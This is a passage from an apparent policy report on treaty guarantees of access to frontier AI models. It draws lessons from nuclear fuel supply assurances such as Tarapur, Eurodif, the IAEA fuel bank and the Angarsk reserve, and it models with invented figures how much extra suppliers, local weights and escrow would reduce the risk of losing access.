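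The easiest promise for the American government to make is not to block access, because it could keep that promise without relying on anyone else. A promise to use best efforts would help if a company became insolvent, provided the treaty listed the efforts, such as paying for six months of service while the other country found a new supplier. A government that guaranteed continued access would be insuring that country against the failures of companies it doesn't control, so it would probably want a high price or a low cap on what it owed.

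### What could the beneficiary do about a breach?

Legally, a state that breaks a treaty owes more than a company that breaks a contract, because international law requires full reparation for the harm. The ministry in the earlier example could in principle recover the full $60 million cost of moving to another model, with no cap based on the fees it paid. But it is hard to make the home state pay, or restore access while the ministry still needs it.

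The obvious response to a breach is to stop performing too. The 1969 convention lets a state suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which includes violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. A permanent cut-off would clearly qualify, but a 19-day interruption might not, so the treaty should define how many days of interruption count as a material breach.

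A state that reacted too early could itself be at fault. In the Danube case, Hungary announced the end of the treaty in May 1992 because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. Czechoslovakia did not divert it until October, and the ICJ held that Hungary had acted prematurely. A beneficiary state that restarted its AI programme when it first heard of a possible export ban could face the same objection. The convention also requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

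If a treaty has many parties, the state most affected by a breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault, but it may still owe its promise to everyone else. A promise not to build frontier AI can't be suspended toward the United States alone, because a model built in response to an American breach would also break the promise to Japan and Brazil. The convention lets any other party suspend its own performance if one party's breach radically changes everyone's position, but the others could dispute that it had. A treaty that expressly released the beneficiary state from its promise after a breach would be safer.

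Even after its release, the beneficiary state would need years to build an AI programme, so the threat of building one does less to deter a cut-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off on the first day of a president's four-year term brings the home state a benefit of 5 a year, and that a rival programme, once built, causes it a loss of 20 a year. If the beneficiary state can build the programme in one year, the home state gains 20 over the term and loses 60. If building takes five years, the home state still gains 20, and the whole loss falls on a later president. A government that thinks mainly about its own term would therefore have little to fear from a state that builds slowly.

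If the home state breaks its promise, the beneficiary state could also take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as withholding trade benefits, but that a state may use to make another state resume its obligations. They must be proportionate and may not involve force. They will affect the home state only if the beneficiary state has something the home state values.

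In 2005, Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling. Two years later, an arbitrator allowed it to withhold $21 million a year in trade benefits, including protection for American copyrights, though it had asked for $3.4 billion. Years afterwards, Antigua was still complaining that the United States had not complied. A similar right would be more useful to a state that held model weights on its own servers than to one with only hosted access, because a state with the weights could suspend the supplier's intellectual property rights and keep using its copy.

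Arbitration requires the home state's consent, which the beneficiary state should obtain in the treaty. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels. In 2005, a year after the ruling on Medellín and the other Mexicans, it withdrew from the protocol that had let Mexico bring that case. The treaty should therefore preserve the right to arbitrate after a state withdraws from it.

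Mexico's case took about 15 months, which is quick for a dispute between states. Even if a tribunal ordered the United States to restore access to a frontier model, the model would be badly out of date after that long. Tribunals can order temporary measures within weeks, but the execution of Medellín shows that the United States may not carry them out. Damages are more likely to still be useful that long after the cut-off, but state immunity protects most American government property from being seized to pay them.

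### Are companies steadier than governments?

Companies have some advantages over governments as partners, because they want to keep their paying customers and have fewer unrelated disputes with them. Anthropic, for example, has no reason to suspend Claude in Britain over the rules on hormone-treated beef. When the US government paused the technology deal, the *Washington Examiner* reported that companies' investment plans, worth about $40 billion, were believed to be unaffected. In March, Joseph told the Business and Trade Committee that much of the cooperation between companies was continuing.

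The British case only partly favours companies, however. Kirkwood reports that by October companies including OpenAI had abandoned some of the investment pledges linked to the deal. It is also hard to tell how much the governments' agreement contributed. Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, reports that Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, credited it with £300 billion of commercial activity. But investors had told the committee that they were already making their investments and that such deals were not decisive. If the investors were right, business interest explains both why the projects continued during the pause and why some later ended.

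A company will probably keep serving a country next year if doing so is profitable. A treaty is meant for when serving that country becomes unprofitable or politically awkward. Companies can then use termination clauses to end their commitments, and governments can use security exceptions and withdrawal clauses. However, only a government can give up its own right to interfere with access.

The value of a state's promise depends on the other risks to access. Suppose that each year there is a 4 percent chance that the home state stops access and a separate 3 percent chance that the supplier fails or leaves. Access then has a 24 percent chance of lasting 20 years. A treaty that halved the risk from the home state would raise this to 36 percent. Even a promise never to interfere that was certain to be kept would raise it only to 54 percent, below the 57 percent that the dependent state needed,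 because the supplier could still fail or leave.

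## How have suppliers and states shared the guarantee of nuclear fuel?

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises this to between 3 and 5 percent. The same technology can raise it to about 90 percent, enough for a bomb, so governments that fear the spread of nuclear weapons want few countries to have it.

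The roles in nuclear fuel supply resemble those in an AI access deal. In 2006 four companies led the world market for uranium enrichment: Areva of France, Tekhsnabexport of Russia, USEC of the United States, and Urenco, a British, Dutch and German venture. They supplied customers under commercial contracts but needed government permission to export. Most other countries were customers, and several proposals asked them to stay out of enrichment in return for a more secure supply.

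They had no duty to agree. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives its members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which many members take to include enrichment. Some also remembered what had happened to India and Iran.

### Tarapur and Eurodif

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and India agreed to run the station on no other fuel. General Electric built the two reactors, but the uranium came from the US government's plants, so the government both sold the fuel and licensed its export.

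India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada rather than from Tarapur. In 1978 Congress made nuclear exports conditional on the buyer opening all its nuclear sites to international inspection, and India refused. In 1980 the American nuclear regulator unanimously rejected new shipments to Tarapur, but President Carter overruled it and the Senate allowed the shipments by 48 votes to 46. Business India (1993) reports that the United States applied the 1978 law retroactively and stopped supplying fuel from 1983, ten years early. The United States also urged other countries to halt nuclear exports to India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010).

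France took over the Tarapur deliveries in 1983 with American agreement. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief from an American group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that France was only delivering on behalf of the United States, which could therefore suspend the French shipments too. France supplied fuel until the original agreement was about to expire in 1993, then declined to continue. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India join the NPT. China, and later Russia, then sold India fuel for the station.

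The reactors kept running, but the output of each fell from 210 to 160 megawatts. Business India attributes the drop to an American embargo on spare parts, a shortage that French uranium could not fix.

Iran tried to protect its access to nuclear fuel by owning part of its supplier. Eurodif, founded in 1973, was an enrichment company based in France with Belgian, Italian, Spanish and Iranian partners. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, a loan that would have entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the plant's output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

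Iran's new government cancelled its uranium deal with France after the 1979 revolution, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. The two sides then argued about money until the end of 1991, when they settled and Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest. By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. The French government refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

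Iran kept its shares, about 10 percent of Eurodif, through a holding company. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that the 1991 settlement gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Eurodif never delivered any to Iran, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* confirms. Iranian officials cite the episode as proof that foreign supply is unreliable and that Iran must enrich for itself. They leave out that Iran cancelled first, but they are right that part-ownership did not get Iran any fuel once the French government objected.

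Governments made the decisive choices in both disputes. No company withdrew from India or Iran for commercial reasons, and the later schemes are mostly designed to protect customers from government decisions.

### The industry's three levels

Governments had looked at shared control of nuclear fuel in the 1970s without agreeing on a way forward, the IAEA recalls. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, is the international body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, revived the idea in 2004, and the industry responded two years later. The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2006), written by a group that included the four main enrichment companies, proposed three levels of protection:

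1. **The market.** A customer that loses one supplier buys from another or uses its own stocks.
2. **Collective backup.** If a contract stops for political reasons, the other enrichment companies deliver instead.
3. **Government reserves.** If they cannot, governments release enriched uranium from stocks.

Suppose a reactor needs 120,000 separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment) a year and the American government forbids USEC to deliver them. USEC or the customer notifies the IAEA. The agency checks that the customer has complied with inspections and that the stoppage is political, then notifies the other three companies, which supply 40,000 units each. A standard clause in the original contract commits them to do so, and they receive compensation for the cost of standing ready.

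The second level covers only political stoppages unrelated to weapons concerns. An enrichment company's commercial or capacity problems would not trigger it, so a customer whose supplier became insolvent would have to rely on the market. The association thought the market could cope, pointing out that customers had got through a fire at an Australian producer's plant and a flood at a Canadian mine, and that no supply disruption had ever reduced electricity generation. Tarapur fits that record only because a shortage of parts, not fuel, reduced its power.

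To qualify, the customer's country had to give up building or running enrichment plants. This was the closest any of these schemes came to the AI access bargain, but the guarantee it offered in return had a large gap. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a promise by companies can't protect a customer from embargoes that governments impose on those companies. The industry had noticed this, and in its plan it asked for commitments that only governments could give. Supplier countries would formally commit to allow backup exports, and all IAEA members would commit not to retaliate against a company that stepped in.

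The six governments with commercial enrichment plants offered a weaker assurance in June 2006. They would "endeavor to allow" backup exports and, in principle, avoid opposing one another's exports. The IAEA would look for a willing supplier, and suppliers would have no fixed shares of the backup supply. Customers could not be pursuing enrichment when they asked for help, but they would not have to renounce it permanently. UNIDIR notes that countries able to meet all the conditions already had reliable access to the market.

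### Britain's advance consent

Britain's original paper, circulated in French as the IAEA's *Communication datée du 30 mai 2007 reçue de la mission permanente* (2007), explains that a country without its own uranium would find it hard to keep a physical reserve. Britain therefore proposed an "enrichment bond", in which the supplier's government would promise the customer and the IAEA in advance that it would not stop its companies from delivering. The IAEA would have the final say on whether the customer met the conditions.

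The IAEA's board approved a later version, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, in March 2011, with 26 votes in favour and eight abstentions, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011). The model agreement, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), works as follows:

1. The two governments agree the text with the IAEA while the company and its customer negotiate the supply contract. They attach a copy of the future export licence.
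2. The company and the customer sign the contract, and then the two governments and the IAEA sign the assurance.
3. The IAEA's director general confirms that the customer's country belongs to the NPT, accepts full inspections and has no unresolved inspection issues before the board.
4. The home state promptly issues the licence. It may not suspend or revoke it unless its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require this.

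The last exception is wide, because the standards include domestic legislation and the model agreement does not limit them to those in force at signature. The American law of 1978 was a published standard, so even if the United States had signed such an agreement with India before that law passed, Congress could probably still have stopped the fuel for Tarapur without breaching the agreement.

The agreement gives better protection against an official who wants to stop a shipment over an unrelated dispute, or without giving a reason, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The official would first have to find a published rule that required stopping the shipment.

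Other terms also favour the home state. The assurance lasts up to three years, but the customer's duties on using and guarding the uranium continue after it expires. If the home state suspends the licence under one of the exceptions, it may ask for the uranium back. The parties settle disputes by negotiation unless they agree on another method. The IAEA, which Britain had described in 2007 as the guarantor, confirms the customer's eligibility and has almost no other obligations. So if the home state broke its promise, the customer would have a claim under the treaty but no tribunal to hear it and no replacement fuel.

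A "stand-by" version would partly fix this. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear fuel assurance*, the customer would sign a contract with a reserve supplier in another country, whose government would consent in advance. If the first supplier's government stopped deliveries for non-commercial reasons, the reserve supplier would take over. The customer would have to do some work before any crisis, but would be protected if the first government broke its promise.

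### The reserves in Russia and Kazakhstan

Two reserves with IAEA approval go further and set uranium aside for customers:

| | Angarsk, Russia | IAEA bank, Kazakhstan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | 90 tonnes |
| Owner before release | Russia | The IAEA |
| Cost | About $250 million, which Russia paid | $150 million in pledges for set-up and estimated running costs until 2036 |
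| IAEA board vote | November 2009: 23 for, 8 against, 3 abstaining | December 2010: 28 for, none against, 6 abstaining |
| Who decides on release | The IAEA's director general, on criteria set in advance | The same |
| Price to the customer | Market price | Market price |

Russia and the IAEA signed the Angarsk agreement in March 2010 to set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* (2010). The reserve is next to an enrichment plant in Siberia. In a release, as Horner describes in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, the customer would pay in advance and Russia would ship the uranium to St Petersburg. There the IAEA would take ownership, immediately transfer it to the customer, and then pay Russia. The board does not vote on each request, so its members can't use a customer's emergency to settle other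 disputes.

Russia has promised in advance to permit the export of these releases. This could help a country that has lost an American or French supplier, but it is a less convincing guarantee for one that Russia has cut off. Russia would own the uranium and control the railway carrying it until it reached the port. If Russia refused to ship, the IAEA would have only a legal claim.

The bank in Kazakhstan avoids that problem because the IAEA has owned it from the start. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan later also contributed and provided the site, a metallurgical plant in the east of the country. The first uranium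 arrived in October 2019.

A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get the uranium any other way. The country must also accept full inspections and have no open inspection issues before the IAEA's board. These are the same kinds of conditions as in the British scheme, and the IAEA can check them from its own records.

The IAEA owns the uranium in the bank but still depends on some governments. Kazakhstan has no coast, so the uranium has to cross other countries. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the agency negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China, and that the French part of the stock travelled by ship to Russia and then by train. The agency's agreement with Kazakhstan, published by zakonpravo.kz, covers exports and moving the bank, which would matter if relations with the host deteriorated.

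The bank is also small. Its 90 tonnes would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or provide three of its regular reloads. The United Arab Emirates has four reactors of about 1,400 megawatts each. If fuel needs scale with capacity, reloading all four once would take about 168 tonnes, nearly twice what the bank holds. The bank's uranium is also in the form of uranium hexafluoride, which a factory has to turn into fuel assemblies for a particular type of reactor. If the only suitable factory were in the country that had imposed the embargo, the bank would not help.

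Nobody had requested uranium from the IAEA's fuel bank by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The IAEA had planned for the bank to be used rarely, so the lack of requests doesn't mean it has failed. The bank may even discourage governments from cutting off a reactor's fuel, since an embargo would achieve less. But competition among several suppliers would also explain the lack of requests, and the agency's delivery speed is still untested.

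Other plans divided control differently. The United States set aside 17 tonnes of weapons uranium to dilute into reactor fuel, but American law required it to keep control of the stock. Its ambassador to the IAEA conceded that this would reassure some countries and perhaps not others. Germany proposed an enrichment plant run by companies, with the IAEA licensing its exports. The host country would hand administration of the site and certain sovereign rights over it to the agency. This would have removed the home state's veto, but it required a country willing to give up control of part of its territory, and nobody has built the plant.

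### Why customers were suspicious

Almost all the proposals came from countries that already sold nuclear fuel or hoped to. UNIDIR reports that many potential customers were indifferent and others feared a cartel. South Africa's energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned that the schemes could deepen existing inequalities and undermine the bargain underlying the NPT. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the main goal of the British scheme was to create hurdles for developing countries, according to Trend's *UK's proposed draft resolution, a diplomatic failure* (2011).

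The countries that did not support the Angarsk reserve in 2009 said it could erode their rights under the NPT. The eight opponents were Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia and Venezuela had no working power reactors, so they had no immediate need for fuel. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had already built enrichment plants. Most of the eight were voting on what they might be allowed to do later, so better delivery terms would probably not have changed their votes.

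Supporters of the Kazakhstan bank won more votes a year later, partly by dropping the demand that states refrain from developing their own fuel cycles. Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, quotes the founding document, which says eligibility "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela moved from opposition to abstention. American lobbying and changes in the board's membership also helped. India voted in favour but said it wanted to take part as a supplier.

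The American version made some countries more interested in enrichment. The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which President George W. Bush's administration announced in 2006, would have divided the world into countries that supplied fuel and countries that bought it. UNIDIR reports that Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa then expressed interest in acquiring enrichment, partly because the chance to become a supplier might soon disappear. The United States shelved its plan to make members renounce enrichment. The partnership continued under President Obama as an international forum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Justen's worry that countries might speed up their AI work to gain bargaining power therefore has a precedent, although none of these four countries later built a commercial enrichment industry.

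### Did any country give up enrichment?

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a country that agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. It made that pledge in January 2009, when it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The final agreement came into force that December and promised the UAE terms at least as favourable as those the United States gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons.

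The fuel reserves can hardly have been the main reason the UAE gave up enrichment. It had pledged money to the IAEA bank in 2008, but the board did not approve the bank until almost two years after the UAE gave up enrichment, and the uranium arrived nine years after the approval. UNIDIR describes the agreement as part of an American effort that used help with finance, infrastructure and training. The UAE got access to American nuclear technology and a good reputation for its programme in a region where any nuclear plan attracts suspicion. In 2012 its nuclear company spread its commercial risk by signing contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers, including British, French and Russian companies.

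Taiwan made a similar pledge in its 2014 agreement with the United States, on which it also depends for its defence. In both cases, the country gave up enrichment as part of a wider relationship with one powerful partner. No country has clearly done so because of an international fuel guarantee.

Iran, by contrast, kept enriching uranium even though Russia had a contract to supply its power station at Bushehr and take back the used fuel. Iran's uranium stockpile was still under negotiation in June 2026, when RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan might take custody of it. A fuel guarantee does little to dissuade a government that wants enrichment for other reasons, such as the option of building a weapon.

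### Uranium keeps, but models go out of date

Customers can manage with imperfect promises about nuclear fuel because a cutoff would not stop their reactors immediately. A reactor runs for a year or more between reloads. The World Nuclear Association notes that fuel is easy to stockpile, since it takes up little space and costs little compared with the electricity it produces. If a reactor refuels once a year and the operator keeps one reload in store, it can run for at least a year after the last delivery. The IAEA bank could add about three years. A government could use that time to negotiate, go to court or find another supplier.

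Users of Fable 5 lost access the same evening and had no stock to draw on. A country could store a model's weights, but unlike uranium, they would lose value. The uranium that arrived in Kazakhstan in 2019 is still as useful to a reactor as it was then, and the IAEA mainly has to keep the cylinders certified for transport. A bank that had stored an AI model in the same month might hold GPT-2, OpenAI's main language model of that year, which could write a few passable paragraphs.

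Uranium is also more interchangeable. A fuel factory can use uranium from any of the main enrichment companies, but a ministry that changes its AI model may have to test or rebuild its software. And the enrichment companies answered to several governments that often disagreed, whereas the best AI models come mainly from two countries. The devices transfer unevenly:

| Device | With nuclear fuel | With frontier AI |
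| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup by other companies | Works if their governments allow it | Transfers in part: switching takes work, and one government can stop several suppliers at once |
| Advance consent to export | Limits arbitrary refusals | Transfers well, and matters more because users have no stocks |
| Reserve with an international owner | Can last for decades | Useful as a stopgap, with regular new models and computing power to run them |
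| Release on criteria set in advance | Avoids a political vote | Transfers if somebody can check the criteria |
| Inspections as a condition | The IAEA already carries them out | Needs a new inspection system |
| Return of supplied goods after a breach | Inspectors can account for the uranium | Fails for model weights, because a state could keep a hidden copy |
| Shares in the supplier | Gave Iran money but no fuel | Likely to have the same weakness |

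## Could companies, states and an international body share the guarantee?

A hybrid guarantee makes each party answer for the failures it can prevent or repair. The supplier answers for its own solvency and decisions, the home state for its export orders, and an international body for holding assets and certifying that access has stopped. Seven devices could go into one:

| Device | If the supplier becomes insolvent | If the supplier drops the country | If the home state stops access |
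| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance export consent | No help | No help | Makes this less likely |
| Home state's duty to find a substitute | Helps | Helps | Little help, since the same government caused the loss |
| Suppliers in two or more home states | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless both states act at once |
| Weights in a secured local data centre | Helps until the model is out of date | The same | The same, if the home state doesn't control the keys |
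| Escrow with an international body | Helps until the model is out of date | The same | Helps only if the deposit is outside the home state |
| Bonds, letters of credit, insurance | Money only | Money only | Money only, if the terms cover official orders |
| Right to resume development | Takes years | Takes years | Takes years, but may deter |

### Would a home state limit its own emergency powers?

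Advance consent is the cheapest option. The home state would permit a named country to use every model that its own companies sell to domestic customers, with a narrow exception, such as a 30-day suspension of access reviewed by an expert panel. The home state would spend almost no money but would give up some freedom to act in an emergency.

The exception could be limited in scope as well as in time. Fable 5 already passed some cybersecurity requests to an older model. A government worried about cyberattacks could order the supplier to do this with all such requests from abroad, and foreign hospitals would keep the new model for everything else. Rasser (2026) argues for a middle course in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

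The American government has commercial reasons to accept such limits. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the June order damaged the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading voices said the order had backfired by pushing allies away.

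Security officials will probably want to restrict access. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, expects restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up, because companies will build models with far greater cyber and military capabilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on hardware that could enforce agreements between states, calls it "a big ask" for a state to give up or share a large technological lead. It predicts that leading states will prefer narrower promises, such as a promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' security.

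Even America's military allies have no assured access to the most sensitive models. NATO lost access to Mythos ten days after gaining it, according to Andersson Lipcsey (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that in July Washington was still deciding which NATO members could use the most cyber-capable models.

A home state might therefore accept limits for ordinary commercial models and refuse them for the most dangerous ones. That compromise would be reasonable if the two groups stayed separate, but they may not. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were built on the same system, and as general models improve, more of them may count as dangerous. The state's consent to limits would then cover a shrinking share of the best models.

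States might get better terms by bargaining together. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj describes Judith Dada's proposal that countries holding parts of the AI supply chain bargain jointly for access. The Netherlands would bring the chip-equipment maker ASML, South Korea its memory chips and Japan its semiconductor equipment. The United States could break up such a group by offering each member a separate deal. A small beneficiary state would bring little to the group, so the others would need a reason to include it.

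### The substitute that India was promised

A home state could also promise that if a supplier stops serving the beneficiary for its own reasons, another company will take over within, say, 30 days. The promise could take effect after ten days without service. Most of the cost would come from spare capacity. The country of five million people in the escrow example needed about 2,800 chips, and keeping that many idle would cost $74 million a year. The cost would be much lower if the standby company could rent the chips to other customers until the country needed them.

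The United States made India a similar promise about nuclear fuel, in a 2007 agreement that U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) reproduces. After Tarapur, India wanted protection against another cut-off, and the agreement offered several kinds:

- The United States would support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors.
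- It would join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA.
- If supplies stopped anyway, the two governments would convene "friendly supplier countries", such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them.
- India could take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running.

In return, India accepted permanent inspections of its civilian nuclear sites.

The promises were weaker than they looked. Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compares them with American law and with what officials told Congress. The officials said the assurances covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, which excluded any that followed a nuclear test. Under a 2006 law, if the United States halted its own exports, it should try to get other countries to stop supplying India too. Neither the cooperation agreement nor India's agreement with the IAEA defined "corrective measures". Congress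 wrote into law that any reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", which could mean far less than a reactor's lifetime supply of fuel.

Congress had a fair reason for this, because it did not want to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. An AI treaty would need a similar limit for a state that secretly trained a frontier model. The treaty should list the conduct that forfeits the guarantee and cover every other interruption, and its implementing law should use the same words. The treaty should also name the standby company and the capacity.

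The Indian agreement is also far too slow for AI. A government can demand urgent consultations once an export licence has been delayed for four months, and the other side then has up to 30 days to hold them. A government that has just banned exports for security reasons won't help a foreign company deliver the same thing, and no drafting can solve that problem. The duty to find a substitute therefore mainly protects against failures by companies.

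### How much do extra suppliers help?

India also spread its purchases. Its government told parliament that Russia, Canada, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were helping to meet the country's nuclear energy needs (Lok Sabha, *Assistance from other Countries*, 2022). Wadhwa (2026) describes India's newer contracts, including one with Canada worth C$2.6 billion, as a shift from dependence on suppliers to "portfolio management", with supply lines that differ politically as well as commercially.

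An AI pool would work similarly. Suppliers in at least two home states would each serve part of the country's needs and promise to take over if another supplier stopped for any reason. The home governments would consent in advance. The country would have to pay for reserved capacity and keep its software working with each supplier's model.

A calculation with invented risks shows what this could achieve. Suppose that each year a supplier has a 3 percent chance of failing and a home state has a 10 percent chance of interrupting access, and that these events are all independent. The 10 percent is deliberately more pessimistic than the 4 percent in the earlier example. Any interruption counts as losing that route for the year.

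| Arrangement | Chance of avoiding total loss in one year | Over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One supplier | 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873 | 26% |
| Three suppliers in one home state | (1 − 0.03³) × 0.90 ≈ 0.900 | 35% |
| The same, with the state risk halved | (1 − 0.03³) × 0.95 ≈ 0.950 | 60% |
| One supplier in each of two home states | 1 − 0.127² ≈ 0.984 | 85% |

The ten-year figures are the one-year figures raised to the tenth power. In the last row, 0.127 (1 − 0.873) is the chance of losing a given route in one year. The beneficiary loses all access only if it loses both routes in the same year.

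Two extra companies under the same government add only nine percentage points, because one order can stop all three. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when, as Winter-Levy notes, the US government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A treaty that halves the risk from the home state adds another 25 points.

The 85 percent figure for two home states depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the beneficiary regains any lost route within the year. If every loss were permanent, each route would have a 26 percent chance of lasting ten years, and the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.743², or 45 percent.

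The second assumption is that the two routes fail independently. A war over Taiwan could reduce the supply of chips to both, and a serious cyberattack by an AI system could make both governments restrict access in the same week. Suppose that 3 of the 10 percentage points of state risk come from such shared events. In a year without one, each route still has a 10 percent chance of failing for its own reasons, so there is a 1 percent chance that both fail. The chance of avoiding total loss is then 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96 percent a year and 67 percent over ten years.

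Over 20 years, the 85 percent falls to 72 percent and the 67 percent to 44 percent. The dependent state in the earlier example needed 57 percent, so a modest amount of shared risk could determine whether the bargain is worthwhile.

### Is there a good enough second source?

The calculation also treats both routes as equally useful. China is the only other country with models near the frontier, though how near is disputed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, about 15 percent behind closed ones in performance. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that one of them, Kimi K3, briefly led a web-page coding ranking, just ahead of Fable 5. One coding ranking is weak evidence of performance in medicine or law, but a ministry that fell back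 on such a model would probably keep most of its services running.

Capacity may be the bigger problem. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. If an American order sent 20 countries to Chinese suppliers in the same week, those suppliers might not have enough chips for all of them.

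China could also restrict access. In October 2026 it announced draft export controls that may signal a retreat from open weights, according to CNAS, an American think tank. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritically adopting Chinese models replaces one dependency with another. And the United States may object to a Chinese backup.

A third home state would be safer, but none has comparable models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes the French company Mistral as the closest to a frontier-class open-weight developer outside the United States and China. Leicht suggests that European allies could sustain such a company as a joint fallback. It would protect essential services, but its models would be behind the frontier, so it would not fulfill a promise of access to the best ones.

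### Do local weights defeat the treaty's purpose?

The supplier could instead run its models in a secured data centre on the beneficiary's soil. The supplier would promise to install each new model within a fixed time, its home state would license the transfer, and the beneficiary would pay for the building, chips and guards. No trigger is needed, because the local copy keeps running when the foreign service stops. Leicht recommends such sites for uses that matter to national security, but warns that a country that ran its whole economy this way would go broke. Hosting only the most essential fifth of the workload would cost the country of five million about $15 million a year in chips.

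Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the companies would benefit too, because data centres in other countries would strengthen their position in disputes with the US government. That stronger position also gives the government a reason to refuse.

Whoever holds the key to a beneficiary's local copy of a model controls that copy. The supplier would encrypt the weights so that the chips could run them only with a regularly renewed key. If the supplier issued the key, its government could order it to stop, and the local copy would be no safer than hosted access. If the beneficiary held a permanent key, nobody could stop it from misusing the model. An international body could instead hold the key and renew it every few months unless inspectors found a violation. The body would need staff and equipment outside the supplier's home state, and legal immunity within that state.

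This is close to escrow, except that the deposit is already installed. An ordinary escrow deposit with an international body would cost less, because the weights could stay in a vault until the supplier had failed to deliver for, say, ten days. But the country would then have to wait while engineers set up the model, and the vault would have to be outside the home state.

A local copy could defeat nonproliferation if someone stole or modified it. The Centre for Future Generations points out that users can remove the safeguards from open weights with little effort. A guarded copy is safer only while the guards can stop it from getting out. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and resisting a state takes the fourth or fifth. The beneficiary would also control the land, the power supply and perhaps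 the guards.

The second danger is that the chips could be used to train a new model. Suppose each of the 2,800 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40 percent of that speed. Together they would need almost three years to reach 10^26 operations, which Belfield gives as the threshold for a frontier training run in 2024. That is slow enough for inspectors to notice. But if everyone in the country used AI agents, as in the $3.7 billion version of the escrow example, the country would need 50 times as many chips, which could reach the threshold in about three weeks.

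Local hosting is therefore compatible with the treaty at a small scale, but much less so at a large one. Inspectors could reduce the danger by monitoring how the site uses its chips. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips without seeing the content of their work. A chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported training run.

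### Who would insure the promise?

Money could cover the ministry's $60 million cost of moving to another model, though it couldn't restore the original. The obvious product is political-risk insurance, which Clifford Chance's *A Guide to Political Risk Insurance* (2024) describes as cover for losses from political action or violence. The usual customer is an investor or lender who fears the government of the country receiving the money, whereas a beneficiary state fears the government of the country supplying its service.

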